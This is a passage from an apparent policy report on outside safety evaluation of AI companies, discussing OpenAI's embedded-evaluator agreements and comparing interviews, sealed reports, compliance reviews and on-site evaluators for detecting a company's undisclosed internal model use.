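The effect on other staff is much the same whatever the answer. An outside evaluator needs employees to explain what a dataset leaves out, or that "assistant-next" is checkpoint 41. If employees don't know what they may tell an evaluator, the safe choice is to say as little as possible. California's law doesn't help much, since outside evaluators are not on its list of people who may receive a protected report. The letter's recommendations, which OpenAI said it agreed with, include setting out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A written rule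 would protect the company's secrets as well as its staff. It could, for example, let any employee give an embedded evaluator the dates and names of models, but require approval to share training methods.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Researchers quickly objected that the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and thought OpenAI might well have satisfied the accord but had not met Altman's pledge. As with the promise of 20% of its computing power, OpenAI could have avoided some of the argument by defining its terms when it made the promise.

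### How the methods compare

| Method | Secrecy lost | Independence | Catches best | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews against declarations | Low: staff see statements about their own work, and the interviewer sees them all | Depends on who employs the interviewer | Facts that raise no suspicion alone, such as mismatched forms | Work left out of the declaration, and lies by loyal accomplices |
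| Sealed reports | Very low until reports match | High if the intermediary is outside the company | Weak clues held by several people | Facts nobody finds suspicious, and reports with nothing in common |
| Compliance reviews | Moderate: reviewers see internal records, the public a summary | Moderate, since the company usually chooses and pays them | Conflicts between dated records, after the event | Missing logs, and breaches outside the records they request |
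| Evaluators on site | High: they may see unreleased models and research | Varies, but the company can usually withdraw access | Breaches still in progress, and clues from conversation | Anything outside their scope or compartment |

Interviews look like the most cost-effective way to piece together a divided breach. They cost little, expose few secrets and work even when the employees interviewed suspect nothing. The other personnel-based method, the sealed report, requires somebody to have a suspicion first. Interviews are also easy to make more independent, because an embedded evaluator or an annual reviewer could conduct them. If a sealed report did find a match, the interviewer would know where to start.

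Whether these methods prevent harm may depend on timing. An interviewer who visited for one day every 90 days would have about an 18% chance of arriving during a 16-day breach, although the dated answers would still expose it later. To stop the breach in time, the company would need an evaluator already on site who can see both the testing schedule and the log of internal use. The evaluator would need only two dates and a checkpoint number, not the model's weights or training methods.
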